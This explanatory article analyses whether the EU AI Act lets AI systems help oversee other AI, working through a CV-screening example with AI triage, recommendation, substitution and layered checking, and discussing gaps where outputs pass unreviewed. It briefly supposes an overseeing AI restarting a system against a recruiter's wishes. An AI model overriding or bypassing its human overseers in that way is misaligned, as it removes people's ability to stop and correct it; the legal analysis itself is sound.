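# May AI help oversee AI? Human oversight laws, AI assistance and layered checking

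## What do human oversight laws require, and where could AI come in?

In AI regulation, human oversight means that people monitor an AI system while it is in use and can disregard its output, override it or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires this for certain systems and says the overseers must be "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies or other legal persons.

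The practical difficulty is the volume of outputs to check. Suppose a large employer uses AI software to read CVs and give each applicant a score or a rejection. The software produces 10,000 of these outputs a day, and 1% of them are faulty, perhaps because it misread a degree or marked down an irrelevant career break. If a recruiter needs five minutes to check one output properly, checking them all takes about 833 hours a day, which is full-time work for 104 people. An employer that could spare that many recruiters would probably not have bought the software. The obvious solution is to have a second AI do some of the checking.

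McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, cites a report by the news site 404 Media about contractors who read users' prompts and grade the model's answers for OpenAI. Several reportedly lost that work because they had used AI to do the grading. They were helping to train a model rather than overseeing a hiring tool under the AI Act, so the case is at best an analogy. McClune also makes a more relevant complaint, that the rules call for a competent person with authority but nobody specifies who that person is.

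### Who is who under the Act

The Act divides its duties among several kinds of organisation, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. In the CV example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds a screening tool for its own use is both.

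A market surveillance authority is the national public body that checks whether products, including AI systems, comply with EU law. For some AI systems the Commission's AI Office does this instead, mainly where the same corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

The Act uses "operator" as a collective term for the businesses in the supply chain, covering providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The definition does not separately list the maker of an overseeing AI, meaning an AI system used to check the outputs or conduct of another AI system.

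Most of this matters only for high-risk AI systems, which are subject to the Act's main duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk, with high risk just below the practices that the Act bans. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one; the Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Or it may serve one of the uses in Annex III, whose areas the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic practices.

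CV screening falls under employment. In a worked example on its *Employment* page, the European Commission classes a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk, even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. It takes the same view of a background-check tool for high-volume hiring, where human review is formally part of the process but the tool's output heavily influences who advances. The high-risk duties apply to the system in the running example because it ranks and rejects people, but not to software that only organises the information in CVs into a searchable database.

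### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14, the Act's provision on human oversight, is mainly about how a system must be built. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces it from the consolidated version of 27 July 2026.

Paragraph 1 sets the basic requirement that a high-risk system be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that natural persons can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. A recruitment screening tool that sent out rejections without an interface where a recruiter could see or stop them would have trouble meeting this requirement.

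Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It covers risks from both the system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider specifies the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the Act's definition, foreseeable misuse can result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

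Under paragraph 3, the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. A system may have either or both of two types. Where technically feasible, the provider can build measures into the system before selling it, such as a button that puts a rejection on hold. The provider can also identify measures suitable for the deployer to carry out, such as a weekly review of rejected applications. In both cases, the provider must work out the measures before the system reaches the market.

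Paragraph 4 turns to the people who do the overseeing. The system must reach the deployer in a state that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
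- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools and methods are available;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse what it produced;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

For a recruiter, this roughly means knowing that the software is weak on foreign qualifications, not trusting a score of 83 just because it is a number, and knowing what that score measures. It also means being able to put a rejected applicant back on the list and to switch the software off if it rejects everyone.

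Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which match people at a distance against a database of faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

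Paragraph 5 does not apply to CV screening, but it is a useful comparison. It sets how many people must check each identification that the deployer acts on. Paragraphs 1 to 4 set neither a number of people nor the share of outputs that people must look at.

### The deployer's duty to assign people

A system designed to permit oversight still needs people to oversee it. The second paragraph of Article 26, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to appoint natural persons as overseers. These people must have the competence, training and authority that the job needs, and the deployer must give them the necessary support.

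So the employer in the running example has to pick actual people. A junior recruiter who isn't allowed to reverse a rejection lacks authority, and one who has never learned how the scoring works lacks training. Support is the vaguest of the four conditions, and the article does not define it.

Several neighbouring paragraphs affect how the employer can arrange the work. It must follow the provider's instructions for using the system, but it remains free to organise its own resources and activities when implementing the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The employer, as an organisation, must also monitor the system's operation on the basis of those instructions. If it has reason to think that following them may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must keep the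 automatic logs under its control, ordinarily for at least six months. These can help a reviewer examine a rejection sent in January if a fault is discovered in March. Applicants are entitled to know that the employer is using such a system on them.

### When the duties start

None of this is binding yet. The general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include CV screening, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The recitals give two reasons for the delay, which are that the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities meant to apply them. Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according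 to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. It lists its amendments in numerical order, skipping from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27. The Commission's consolidated page, which labels altered passages, labels none in Article 14. But some of the Omnibus's changes to the surrounding provisions affect how far the two articles reach.

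For systems in Annex I products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 may be reduced because other EU product law already gives equal or better protection. Those articles include Article 14, on human oversight. Machinery has moved to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly, and the Commission is to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules. Neither change affects hiring software.

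If a provider lawfully placed a high-risk system on the market before the start date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once the design changes significantly after that date. The same rule covers later units of the same type and model, as long as the first unit was lawfully on the market before the start date. A screening product that first went on sale in 2026 could therefore stay outside Articles 14 and 26 for years if its maker doesn't significantly change the design, though that seems unlikely for AI software. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

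The Omnibus also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26's requirement that overseers be competent and trained did not change.

Official guidance on oversight is still missing. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, deal only with which systems count as high-risk. The Commission promises further guidelines on how to meet the requirements, and under the Omnibus these are to cover Article 26 along with Articles 8 to 15. Even those will not settle disputes, because the Commission describes its guidelines as not binding and leaves authoritative interpretation of the Act to the EU's Court of Justice.

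### Adding an overseeing AI to the example

Suppose the employer now adds an overseeing AI that reads each CV together with the screening software's output and flags outputs that look wrong. It catches 90% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. These figures are invented, as are the 10,000 and the 1%, and a real employer would have to measure its own.

Of the day's 10,000 outputs, 100 are faulty and 9,900 are sound. The overseeing AI flags 90 of the faulty outputs and 198 of the sound ones, so the recruiters receive 288 cases. At five minutes each, that is 24 hours of work, which three people can do in a day. The other 9,712 outputs, including 10 faulty ones, take effect without human review.

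| | Flagged, so people see it | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound outputs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

This reduces the number of people needed from 104 to three, but it has two drawbacks. More than two thirds of the cases that reach the recruiters are false alarms, because sound outputs so outnumber faulty ones that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 90% of the faulty ones. Also, ten applicants a day get a faulty result that no person has seen, or about 2,500 over a year of 250 working days. The recruiters may also miss some of the 90 faulty cases that do reach them, which these figures don't take into account.

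### Four degrees of AI involvement

An overseeing AI could do more than flag cases. It helps to separate four degrees of involvement, because each raises a different legal question.

1. The AI explains outputs to the overseer. It might add a note that the software rejected an applicant for lacking a licence, and that the licence appears on page two of the CV. A recruiter still chooses what to open and what to do about it, and the number of outputs to get through stays at 10,000. The legal question is about understanding: does the person grasp the output better with the explanation, and what if the explanation is wrong?

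2. The AI selects which cases the overseer sees. This is the arrangement in the table. Recruiters decide all 288 cases that reach them, and the question is what becomes of the requirement of human oversight for the 9,712 that do not.

3. The AI recommends the oversight decision. Each of the 288 cases now arrives with advice to reverse the output or let it stand, and a recruiter accepts or rejects the advice. A person makes every one of these decisions on paper. The question is whether the person is really deciding. If the advice is always to reverse and a tired recruiter clicks through it, 198 sound outputs go the wrong way.

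4. The AI takes the oversight decision. It reverses the 288 outputs itself and no recruiter reviews the result. It corrects 90 faults, overturns 198 sound outputs and leaves 10 faults standing. The question here is whether natural persons are overseeing the system at all.

Explaining and recommending are forms of AI-assisted oversight, in which people keep the decision and use AI to find, rank, explain or check what they review. In substitution, the AI makes an oversight decision that no person then reviews. Selecting is harder to classify. People decide the 288 flagged cases, but no person decides the other 9,712, and the overseeing AI's failure to flag them could be described as a decision of its own. Real products also mix the degrees, since a tool that flags a case usually gives a reason and often a suggestion.

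Recursive oversight is oversight in layers, where one AI checks another and is itself checked by people or a third AI. In the example, the employer would be using it if a third system reviewed the 9,712 outputs that the overseeing AI let pass, or if a recruiter reviewed a random sample of them.

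## Does the EU AI Act let AI tools do part of the overseeing?

The AI Act largely lets AI tools do part of the overseeing, provided that people remain the overseers. It does not forbid using one AI system to check another, and the employer in the CV example may run as many automated checks on its screening software as it likes. It is uncertain how far those checks count towards the human oversight that Articles 14 and 26 require. The hardest case is triage, in which the overseeing AI passes 9,712 outputs a day that no recruiter looks at. No court has interpreted the two articles yet, so the answer depends on their text, some non-binding guidance and how lawyers and researchers interpret both.

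### Where the wording leaves room

The EU's Court of Justice interprets a provision by its wording, context and purpose. The wording of Article 14 leaves considerable room for software. Paragraph 1 calls for "appropriate human-machine interface tools", and paragraph 4 has overseers interpret outputs with the help of "the interpretation tools and methods available". Neither phrase mentions or excludes AI. An AI that tells a recruiter in ordinary language which line of a CV lowered the applicant's score by 30 points would fit both. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, also regard the reference to tools as technology-neutral, based on the text that negotiators had agreed by early 2024. They add that an explanation only a machine can read would probably not be enough.

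Paragraph 3 allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, so the software company could ship the overseeing AI as part of its screening product. Recital 73 also supports this, although recitals only explain the binding text and add no duties of their own. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, summarises the recital in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*. Where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override and that keep it responsive to people, as well as mechanisms that guide and inform the overseers so they can decide whether, when and how to intervene. A rule that freezes all rejections when the rejection rate doubles overnight would be a built-in constraint, and a flag on a suspicious score would inform an overseer. AI could run either of them. But the recital describes both as means of keeping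 people in control, so it offers only weak support for an AI that works without them.

The five abilities in paragraph 4 apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Wojdyło takes this to mean that the intensity of oversight may vary, so people might check a low-risk system at intervals and watch a highly autonomous one constantly. He warns against using the phrase to drop any of the measures. If a system runs too fast for people to oversee, he would rather have the provider change the system, or the deployer accept a slower one, than relax the requirement. Griesel and Matschak also expect demands to stay high, since Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Proportionality is thus a fair argument for letting AI sort CVs as long as recruiters still review them.

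Article 26 also leaves room for AI tools. The "necessary support" that deployers owe their overseers could include software as well as time and colleagues, and the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources would cover buying a checking tool. Automated monitoring fits most easily under paragraph 5, which requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation and does not mention natural persons. That duty may require little, however, since *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that its content depends on the provider's instructions for use. Automated monitoring also would not satisfy the separate duty in paragraph 2 to assign oversight to people.

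An employer that wants to use AI for triage also needs the provider's instructions to allow it. If the instructions require a recruiter to review every rejection, an employer that lets an overseeing AI approve most of them instead breaches Article 26(1), even under the most permissive reading of Article 14.

### What stays with people

The clearest limits are in points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), which cover the powers to set aside an output and to stop the system. Both powers belong to the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", who must be "enabled" to use them.

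This guarantees people the powers but doesn't prevent an AI from having them too. An overseeing AI can halt the screening software after a burst of odd scores without reducing the power of a recruiter who also has a stop button. The system would fail point (e) if the AI could restart the software against the recruiter's wishes, or if only the AI could stop it.

The negotiations support a strict reading of the stop requirement. According to Griesel and Matschak, the European Parliament wanted an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm performance, judged by the state of the art, but negotiators left it out. A software company therefore cannot withhold the stop button on the grounds that its product makes fewer mistakes than recruiters do. Griesel and Matschak find the omission hard to understand, because switching off an AI that monitors a patient's vital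 signs during an operation could be fatal. The final text includes only a milder condition, that the system must halt "in a safe state".

Griesel and Matschak conclude that Article 14(4) allows only natural persons to exercise human oversight. They explain that the text needed clarifying because the Commission's proposal had assigned oversight to the "user", who could be a company. The negotiators were distinguishing human beings from companies. The term "natural persons" also excludes AI systems, although nothing in this account suggests that the negotiators had a second AI in mind.

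Article 26 also has a gap. It requires deployers to assign human oversight to competent people but does not expressly require that oversight take place. Read literally, it might let deployers dispense with oversight, in which case the question of AI assistance would not arise. The negotiations lend this reading some support, because Parliament had proposed an express duty on deployers to implement human oversight, which Griesel and Matschak report was dropped.

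Wojdyło thinks that deployers must ensure oversight despite this gap. The provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures, and the deployer must follow those instructions. Article 27 requires certain deployers to describe how they implement oversight, which would be odd if they were free not to. Recital 66 describes human oversight as necessary for reducing the risks. His conclusion seems right, since Article 14 would achieve little if providers had to make oversight possible but nobody had to carry it out.

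### May two reviewers use the same tool?

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) bars the deployer from acting on a match unless at least two natural persons have "separately verified and confirmed" it. An AI cannot be one of the two, but it is less obvious whether both people may consult the same AI.

The Commission's original proposal, as Griesel and Matschak describe it, required verification by two natural persons but not separate verification. "Separately" came later and presumably adds a requirement. At a minimum, each reviewer has to reach a conclusion without simply adopting the other's. Two people who open the match on their own screens and run the same face-comparison tool would meet that minimum. If "separately" also means that each check should be able to catch the other's mistakes, a shared tool is a problem.

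Some invented figures show why. Suppose that each reviewer, unaided, wrongly confirms 5% of false matches, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both will then be wrong on 0.25% of false matches. If they instead always follow a tool that wrongly endorses only 2%, each reviewer becomes more accurate, but both are now wrong on 2% of false matches, eight times as many as before. Their errors have become correlated, meaning that they occur on the same cases.

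*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a test for the relation between a person and an AI system in general, and it helps here too. The test is whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. A tool that enlarges and aligns two photographs passes, because the reviewers still compare the faces themselves. A tool that only reports a 94% likelihood of a match is more doubtful, because the second person adds hardly anything if the reviewers have nothing else to go on.

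Article 14(5) does not plainly forbid the two reviewers from using the same tool, but relying heavily on it would defeat the apparent purpose of having two people. The cautious approach is for each reviewer to record a view before seeing the tool's conclusion.

### Must people do the overseeing, or be able to do it?

Article 14 has two competing broader readings. The strict reading requires people to do the overseeing, and AI may help them. The functional reading requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, by whatever means work.

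On a strict reading of the Act's wording, an AI cannot be the overseer, because natural persons must be able to oversee a high-risk system and the deployer must assign the oversight to natural persons. Griesel and Matschak take this view, as does Wojdyło, who adds that other machines may oversee an AI system only as an aid to a person. He thinks that person must be aware of how the system operates and what it produces, so an AI may supply relevant information but may not replace that awareness. For example, a recruiter who does not know that the system rejected a candidate lacks the required awareness.

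A strict reader can also answer the objection that an AI might do the job better. Wojdyło traces the oversight requirement to respect for human autonomy, a principle in the 2019 ethics guidelines from a Commission expert group. On this view, oversight is meant to keep humans as the final arbiters of how AI is used, and a low error rate does not achieve that. Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) suggest in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this may be because legislators were willing to tolerate human errors as long as decision-making power did not shift to AI systems.

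The Act's context also supports the strict reading. Under Recital 7, the rules should take account of the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles. In Griesel and Matschak's summary, the declaration extends human oversight to all outcomes that affect people's safety and fundamental rights. Losing a job opportunity because of a software fault could well be such an outcome. However, the declaration is only a political commitment, and it also refers to proportionate measures.

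The functional reading starts from different words in the same sentences, words that describe abilities: people "can" oversee a system "effectively", and overseers are "enabled" to act. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) concludes from this wording that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system but does not require one to be present.

The most careful version, by Baum and Laux, distinguishes a gate from a switch. If no rejection can go out until a recruiter approves it, the recruiter is a gate. If rejections go out unless a recruiter intervenes, the recruiter is a switch. They argue that human oversight in the Act's sense means acting as a switch, standing outside the decision process and correcting it where necessary. An overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision, and someone who clicks "approve" 10,000 times without thinking isn't overseeing any of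 those decisions, despite taking part in all of them.

The contrast with Article 14(5) is probably the best argument from context. When the legislators wanted people to check every output before anyone acted on it, they wrote a rule saying so, and only for remote biometric identification. The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI had offered a broader model, listing among possible forms of oversight a rule that an output takes effect only after a human has reviewed it. Griesel and Matschak observe that the Act doesn't seem to require this, and they criticise the legislators for leaving the frequency and scope of human involvement open.

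Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks. If three alert recruiters with a good tool caught more faults than 104 exhausted ones working through a queue, a reading that required the 104 would do little for applicants. Whether the three would catch more is an empirical question.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that people can oversee AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, by setting limits before the agents act, and that this is compatible with Article 14. For example, people might forbid hiring software to reject anyone for a career break, then let it run. Baum and Laux accept setting limits in advance as a form of control, but distinguish it from ordinary product design. They require that the limits apply to a live process in a particular setting, and that people be able to inspect how the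 system behaves and revise the limits.

In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a discussion thread on a forum that the Commission hosts, Remy Wehrung makes the bolder prediction that AI agents will record the context of decisions and check whether the legal conditions for oversight were met. He doubts that a human must perform every oversight activity. Mototsugu Shiraki replies that AI can verify that a person took an oversight step, but cannot supply the person's reasons if nobody recorded them at the time. These are individuals' comments and carry no official weight. Shiraki's point is still a good one, because a log of who clicked what is little evidence that anyone exercised judgement.

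The functional reading also requires a person. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor operations consciously and is in a position to intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. An employer that had an AI oversee the system, with no person watching, would not meet that definition. The two readings differ mainly on whether a person must attend to individual outputs or may attend to the system's overall behavior and the cases a tool flags.

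### The CV example, task by task

Dividing the work into five tasks shows where this matters. The entries below are inferences from applying the two readings to the running example, not official positions.

| Task | What the overseeing AI does | Strict reading | Functional reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Reads all 10,000 outputs and looks for faults | Yes, as an aid to recruiters who also monitor the system | Yes, if recruiters know what it tends to miss |
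| Triage | Sends 288 outputs to recruiters and lets 9,712 take effect | Doubtful, because no recruiter is aware of the rest | Yes, if the remaining risk is low and recruiters can reopen any case |
| Interpret | Explains why the software rejected an applicant | Yes, if the recruiter still forms a view | Yes, if the explanation is accurate enough to help |
| Decide | Reverses a rejection or lets it stand | No, a recruiter must decide | Only if a recruiter monitors these decisions and can undo them in time |
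| Stop | Halts the software when faults multiply | Yes, if recruiters can also stop it | Yes, if recruiters can also stop it |

Even detection, the easy case, can require interpretation. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats selection as fair if each minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the best-performing group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 30% and the men's 40%, a ratio of 75%, which is below the provider's threshold. A tool could calculate this instantly and raise an alert, but a person would still have to work out whether anyone suffered discrimination. One more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the overseer would not have to adopt the provider's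 statistical measure.

The readings conflict over triage, mainly because point (d) of Article 14(4) requires that overseers be able to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard or reverse an output. A strict reader will object that overseers can't make that decision about a situation they don't know of. A functional reader will answer that recruiters can open any of the 9,712 files, so they have the ability in every case.

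Wojdyło is strict about who does the overseeing, but he suggests that how much people must review, and when, should depend on whether the output is reversible. In his example, an AI monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes suspected cheats. A removed student has lost the exam for good, so a person must examine each removal before it happens. Where people can still undo the result, he thinks later review of selected cases may be enough, such as those the affected person challenges. He also recommends periodic tests of other results, challenged or not.

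A recruiter can put a wrongly rejected applicant back on the list while the vacancy is open, but the mistake is permanent in practice once someone else has the job. An employer that lets the overseeing AI pass 9,712 outputs would be in a stronger legal position if it held vacancies open for a time, told applicants how to contest a result and had people check a sample of what the AI let through.

The sample would help few applicants. Reviewing 200 randomly chosen outputs a day takes almost 17 hours at five minutes each. With ten faulty outputs among the 9,712, recruiters would come across one roughly every five days. The sample helps the employer estimate how much its tool misses, but applicants whose faulty outputs are not sampled still depend on being able to complain.

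*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions for testing a recruitment system against Article 14, including who is responsible for oversight, whether it takes place after each critical step or only at the end, and whether a human remains in control of individual decisions. The last question is hard to answer for AI triage, because a recruiter who could reopen any rejection has some control over all of them but has used it on very few.

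Letting the AI decide is much harder to defend. If it reverses 288 outputs and no recruiter reviews the result, the employer may have improved its hiring process, but it has not carried out human oversight by doing so. The reversals are also automated outputs, and people need to be able to oversee the whole arrangement, including them. The functional reading might allow the AI to reverse outputs if a recruiter monitored the reversals and could undo them before they did harm. Neither reading allows the AI to make decisions that nobody can revisit.

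The Act's text supports the strict reading on who must oversee, since people have to hold the role and the powers. But nothing outside Article 14(5) requires them to inspect every output, so the text supports the functional reading on how much they must look at. AI triage of CVs is therefore probably lawful in principle, if competent recruiters understand how the tool selects cases and can access the others in time to correct them. A court that gave more weight to human autonomy than to risk reduction could well disagree.

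### What the guidance adds

The most detailed official text so far is a guide to human oversight from Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025), and it leans strict. The guide grew out of Spain's pilot scheme for testing AI under regulatory supervision. The December 2025 version is not binding, and the agency planned to revise it after the Digital Omnibus. Under the guide, people must be present at some point in any process that uses a high-risk system, and they can never hand all control to AI.

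AESIA is stricter than the Act about high-volume systems. It acknowledges that people often cannot intervene in every action when a system takes many, but for high-risk uses it still usually recommends that a person validate each one. It is wary of letting the system act and having people review the result afterwards, because the effect on someone's rights may be hard to reverse. In its example of a system that proposes welfare payments, an official goes through the applications one by one. Applied to CV screening, that approach would again require the 104 recruiters. But the guide lets the deployer choose the level of autonomy, and the Act contains no general preference for validating each action.

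The guide is more favourable to tools that help people understand a system. AESIA wants natural-language explanations suited to each reader, whether an official, a technician or an applicant. In its example of an insulin pump, the system triggers alerts for people to manage, and a doctor validates each dose before the patient takes it. AESIA also proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces some deliberately wrong outputs in a test environment to check whether overseers notice. The guide does not deal with one AI overseeing another, but a software company could extend this method to find out whether recruiters challenge an overseeing AI or merely agree with it.

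A technical standard may eventually matter more than the Spanish guide. Griesel and Matschak explain that, under Article 40, if a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August, with public comments open until 7 October. Because it is a draft, following it does not create that presumption.

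The draft's table of contents, which DIN offers free while selling the full text, lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the CV example, a weekly look at past rejections would presumably count as retrospective review, and recruiters responding to flags as alert-triggered intervention. Because it includes these two categories, the draft appears to cover oversight in which people do not approve each output beforehand. That would fit the functional reading better than AESIA's advice does.

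Other headings in the DIN document cover issues already raised in this section, including overload and conflict, interpretation tools, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. For remote biometric identification, one heading refers to "manual reviewer independence mechanisms", so the drafters have at least recognised that two reviewers may influence each other or share a source of error. The headings do not settle whether an AI may raise the alerts, what should happen when people cannot intervene in time, or whether two reviewers may use the same tool.

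The European Commission's promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements would be the natural place to say whether cases that an AI filters out count as overseen.

### Could the Act require AI tools?

The Act may sometimes require AI assistance as well as permit it. If people cannot oversee a system effectively without AI tools, a provider that supplies none may be failing to comply.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems "effectively", and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that effectiveness is the legal standard by which to judge the article. A provider therefore cannot meet the duty on automation bias just by telling overseers that the bias exists. If awareness isn't enough, they think that providers, and deployers too, would have to adopt proportionate measures in line with the latest research. They are discussing measures against automation bias rather than the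 use of AI for oversight, but the same logic applies to anything that makes oversight ineffective, such as volume. Three recruiters who face 10,000 outputs a day can properly inspect fewer than 300 of them. Speed is a further obstacle with AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how hard it is to oversee them when they operate at superhuman speed and scale.

Article 8 ties compliance with the high-risk requirements to the state of the art, so if reliable AI checkers became an ordinary feature of screening products, a company that sold a product without one would have to explain why. Griesel and Matschak raise a similar question about interpretation tools. Article 14 refers only to tools that are "available", and they ask whether these must also be up to date. They find it hard to imagine that the legislators would have been content with outdated technology, but admit that an older tool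 might satisfy the wording if it still led to correct interpretations.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, it needs evidence that the AI tools improve oversight, since a tool that made recruiters complacent would count against compliance. Second, the word "effectively" sets a required result but doesn't specify a method, so the employer could instead hire more recruiters or use the software for fewer vacancies. Wojdyło accepts that some systems will have to become less efficient to make real human oversight possible, and a regulator who agreed with him might tell the employer to slow down before telling it to buy more AI.

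Even so, an employer that insists on processing 10,000 applications a day with three recruiters has few other options. Article 26 entitles those recruiters to the support they need, and it's hard to see how they would have it without a tool to sort the outputs for them.

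## Must the overseeing AI itself be overseen by people?

People must be able to oversee the overseeing AI if it is a high-risk system or part of one. Article 14 makes no exception for AI systems that check other systems. The employer must also assign competent people to oversee any such high-risk system it uses.

This looks like the start of an infinite regress. The overseeing AI flags or passes every output of the screening software, which makes 10,000 more outputs each day. Checking them all by hand would again take 104 recruiters. The employer could buy a third AI to check the 9,712 passes. If its mistakes were unrelated to those of the overseeing AI, then at the same invented rates it would send recruiters another 203 cases and pass about 9,500 outputs that nobody had seen. If the third AI is also high-risk, people must oversee it too.

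The Act requires people to oversee each high-risk system and never requires another AI to do so. The legal chain therefore ends once people can effectively oversee the system in question, and the employer may assign the same recruiters to every system. Each high-risk system still adds work, because its provider has to manage its risks and document it, and its overseers have to understand it. An overseeing AI adds this work only if it is classified as high-risk.

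The main guide to classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December. The draft came out before the Digital Omnibus became law, so parts of it are out of date.

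Some checking tools fall outside the Act's high-risk rules because they are not AI systems. The Act's definition covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, and the European Commission points out that not every automated system meets it. A fixed rule that freezes rejections when their number doubles overnight probably doesn't infer in this way, so adding it would not create another AI system for people to oversee.

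### When the overseer is a safety component

One way an overseeing AI can be high-risk is by meeting the two conditions in Article 6(1), which covers regulated products. The AI must be intended as a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements.

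Article 3(14) defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The European Commission lists "supervision of another system that performs a safety function" among its examples of safety functions, and describes an AI system that uses sensors to supervise a safety component in real time.

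The supervised component need not contain any AI. A manufacturer that adds an AI to monitor an ordinary safety device could therefore give a product its first high-risk AI system. The entry also applies to further layers of supervision. If supervising a safety device is a safety function, then so is supervising the AI that does it. For products, the same reasoning can extend to each AI supervisor the manufacturer adds.

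The Omnibus added to the definition that a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The draft guidelines already used this test, so the entry on supervision should remain. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, convenience or quality control. Under another new paragraph, an AI system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a manufacturer can't avoid the classification by labelling a safety monitor "quality control".

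A lift might have a light beam that stops the doors from closing on a passenger. If the manufacturer adds an AI that monitors the beam's signals and takes the lift out of service when the beam seems to be failing, the AI fulfils a safety function because its purpose is to prevent injury. Annex I covers lifts, and EU law requires an outside body to assess them. The AI is therefore high-risk, even though the light beam is not an AI system. On the European Commission's reading, the AI would still be high-risk if another company supplied it as an add-on or a remote service.

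From 2 August 2028, people must be able to oversee the AI that supervises the light beam, unless the Commission uses its new power to limit Article 14 for lifts. They are unlikely to have to watch every door close, because Article 14 requires measures proportionate to the risk and context. It would probably be enough for a maintenance technician to receive the AI's alerts, know which faults it tends to miss and be able to overrule it or switch it off. Switching the AI off must leave the lift safe, either because the beam still works or because the lift stops.

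The answer differs for machinery. Suppose a camera stops an industrial robot when someone comes too close, and an AI supervises the camera. That AI can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but Article 14 no longer applies to it directly. The replacement requirements in the machinery rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council want them to reflect the section containing Article 14, but did not list Article 26. The manufacturer will presumably have to make human oversight possible, but the factory using the robot may not have to assign people to it, as deployers must under Article 26.

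Annex III also covers safety components in its entry on critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and electricity supply. Here too, the European Commission includes AI that supervises another safety system. No third-party assessment is necessary, but a member state must have identified the operator as a critical entity. The Commission also considers whether a backup could prevent the harm. If an AI warns a grid control centre of likely outages and the warning is only one precaution among several, the Commission would not classify the AI as high-risk. It would classify an AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns. The difference seems to be how much safety depends on the AI, since people may make the final decision in both cases.

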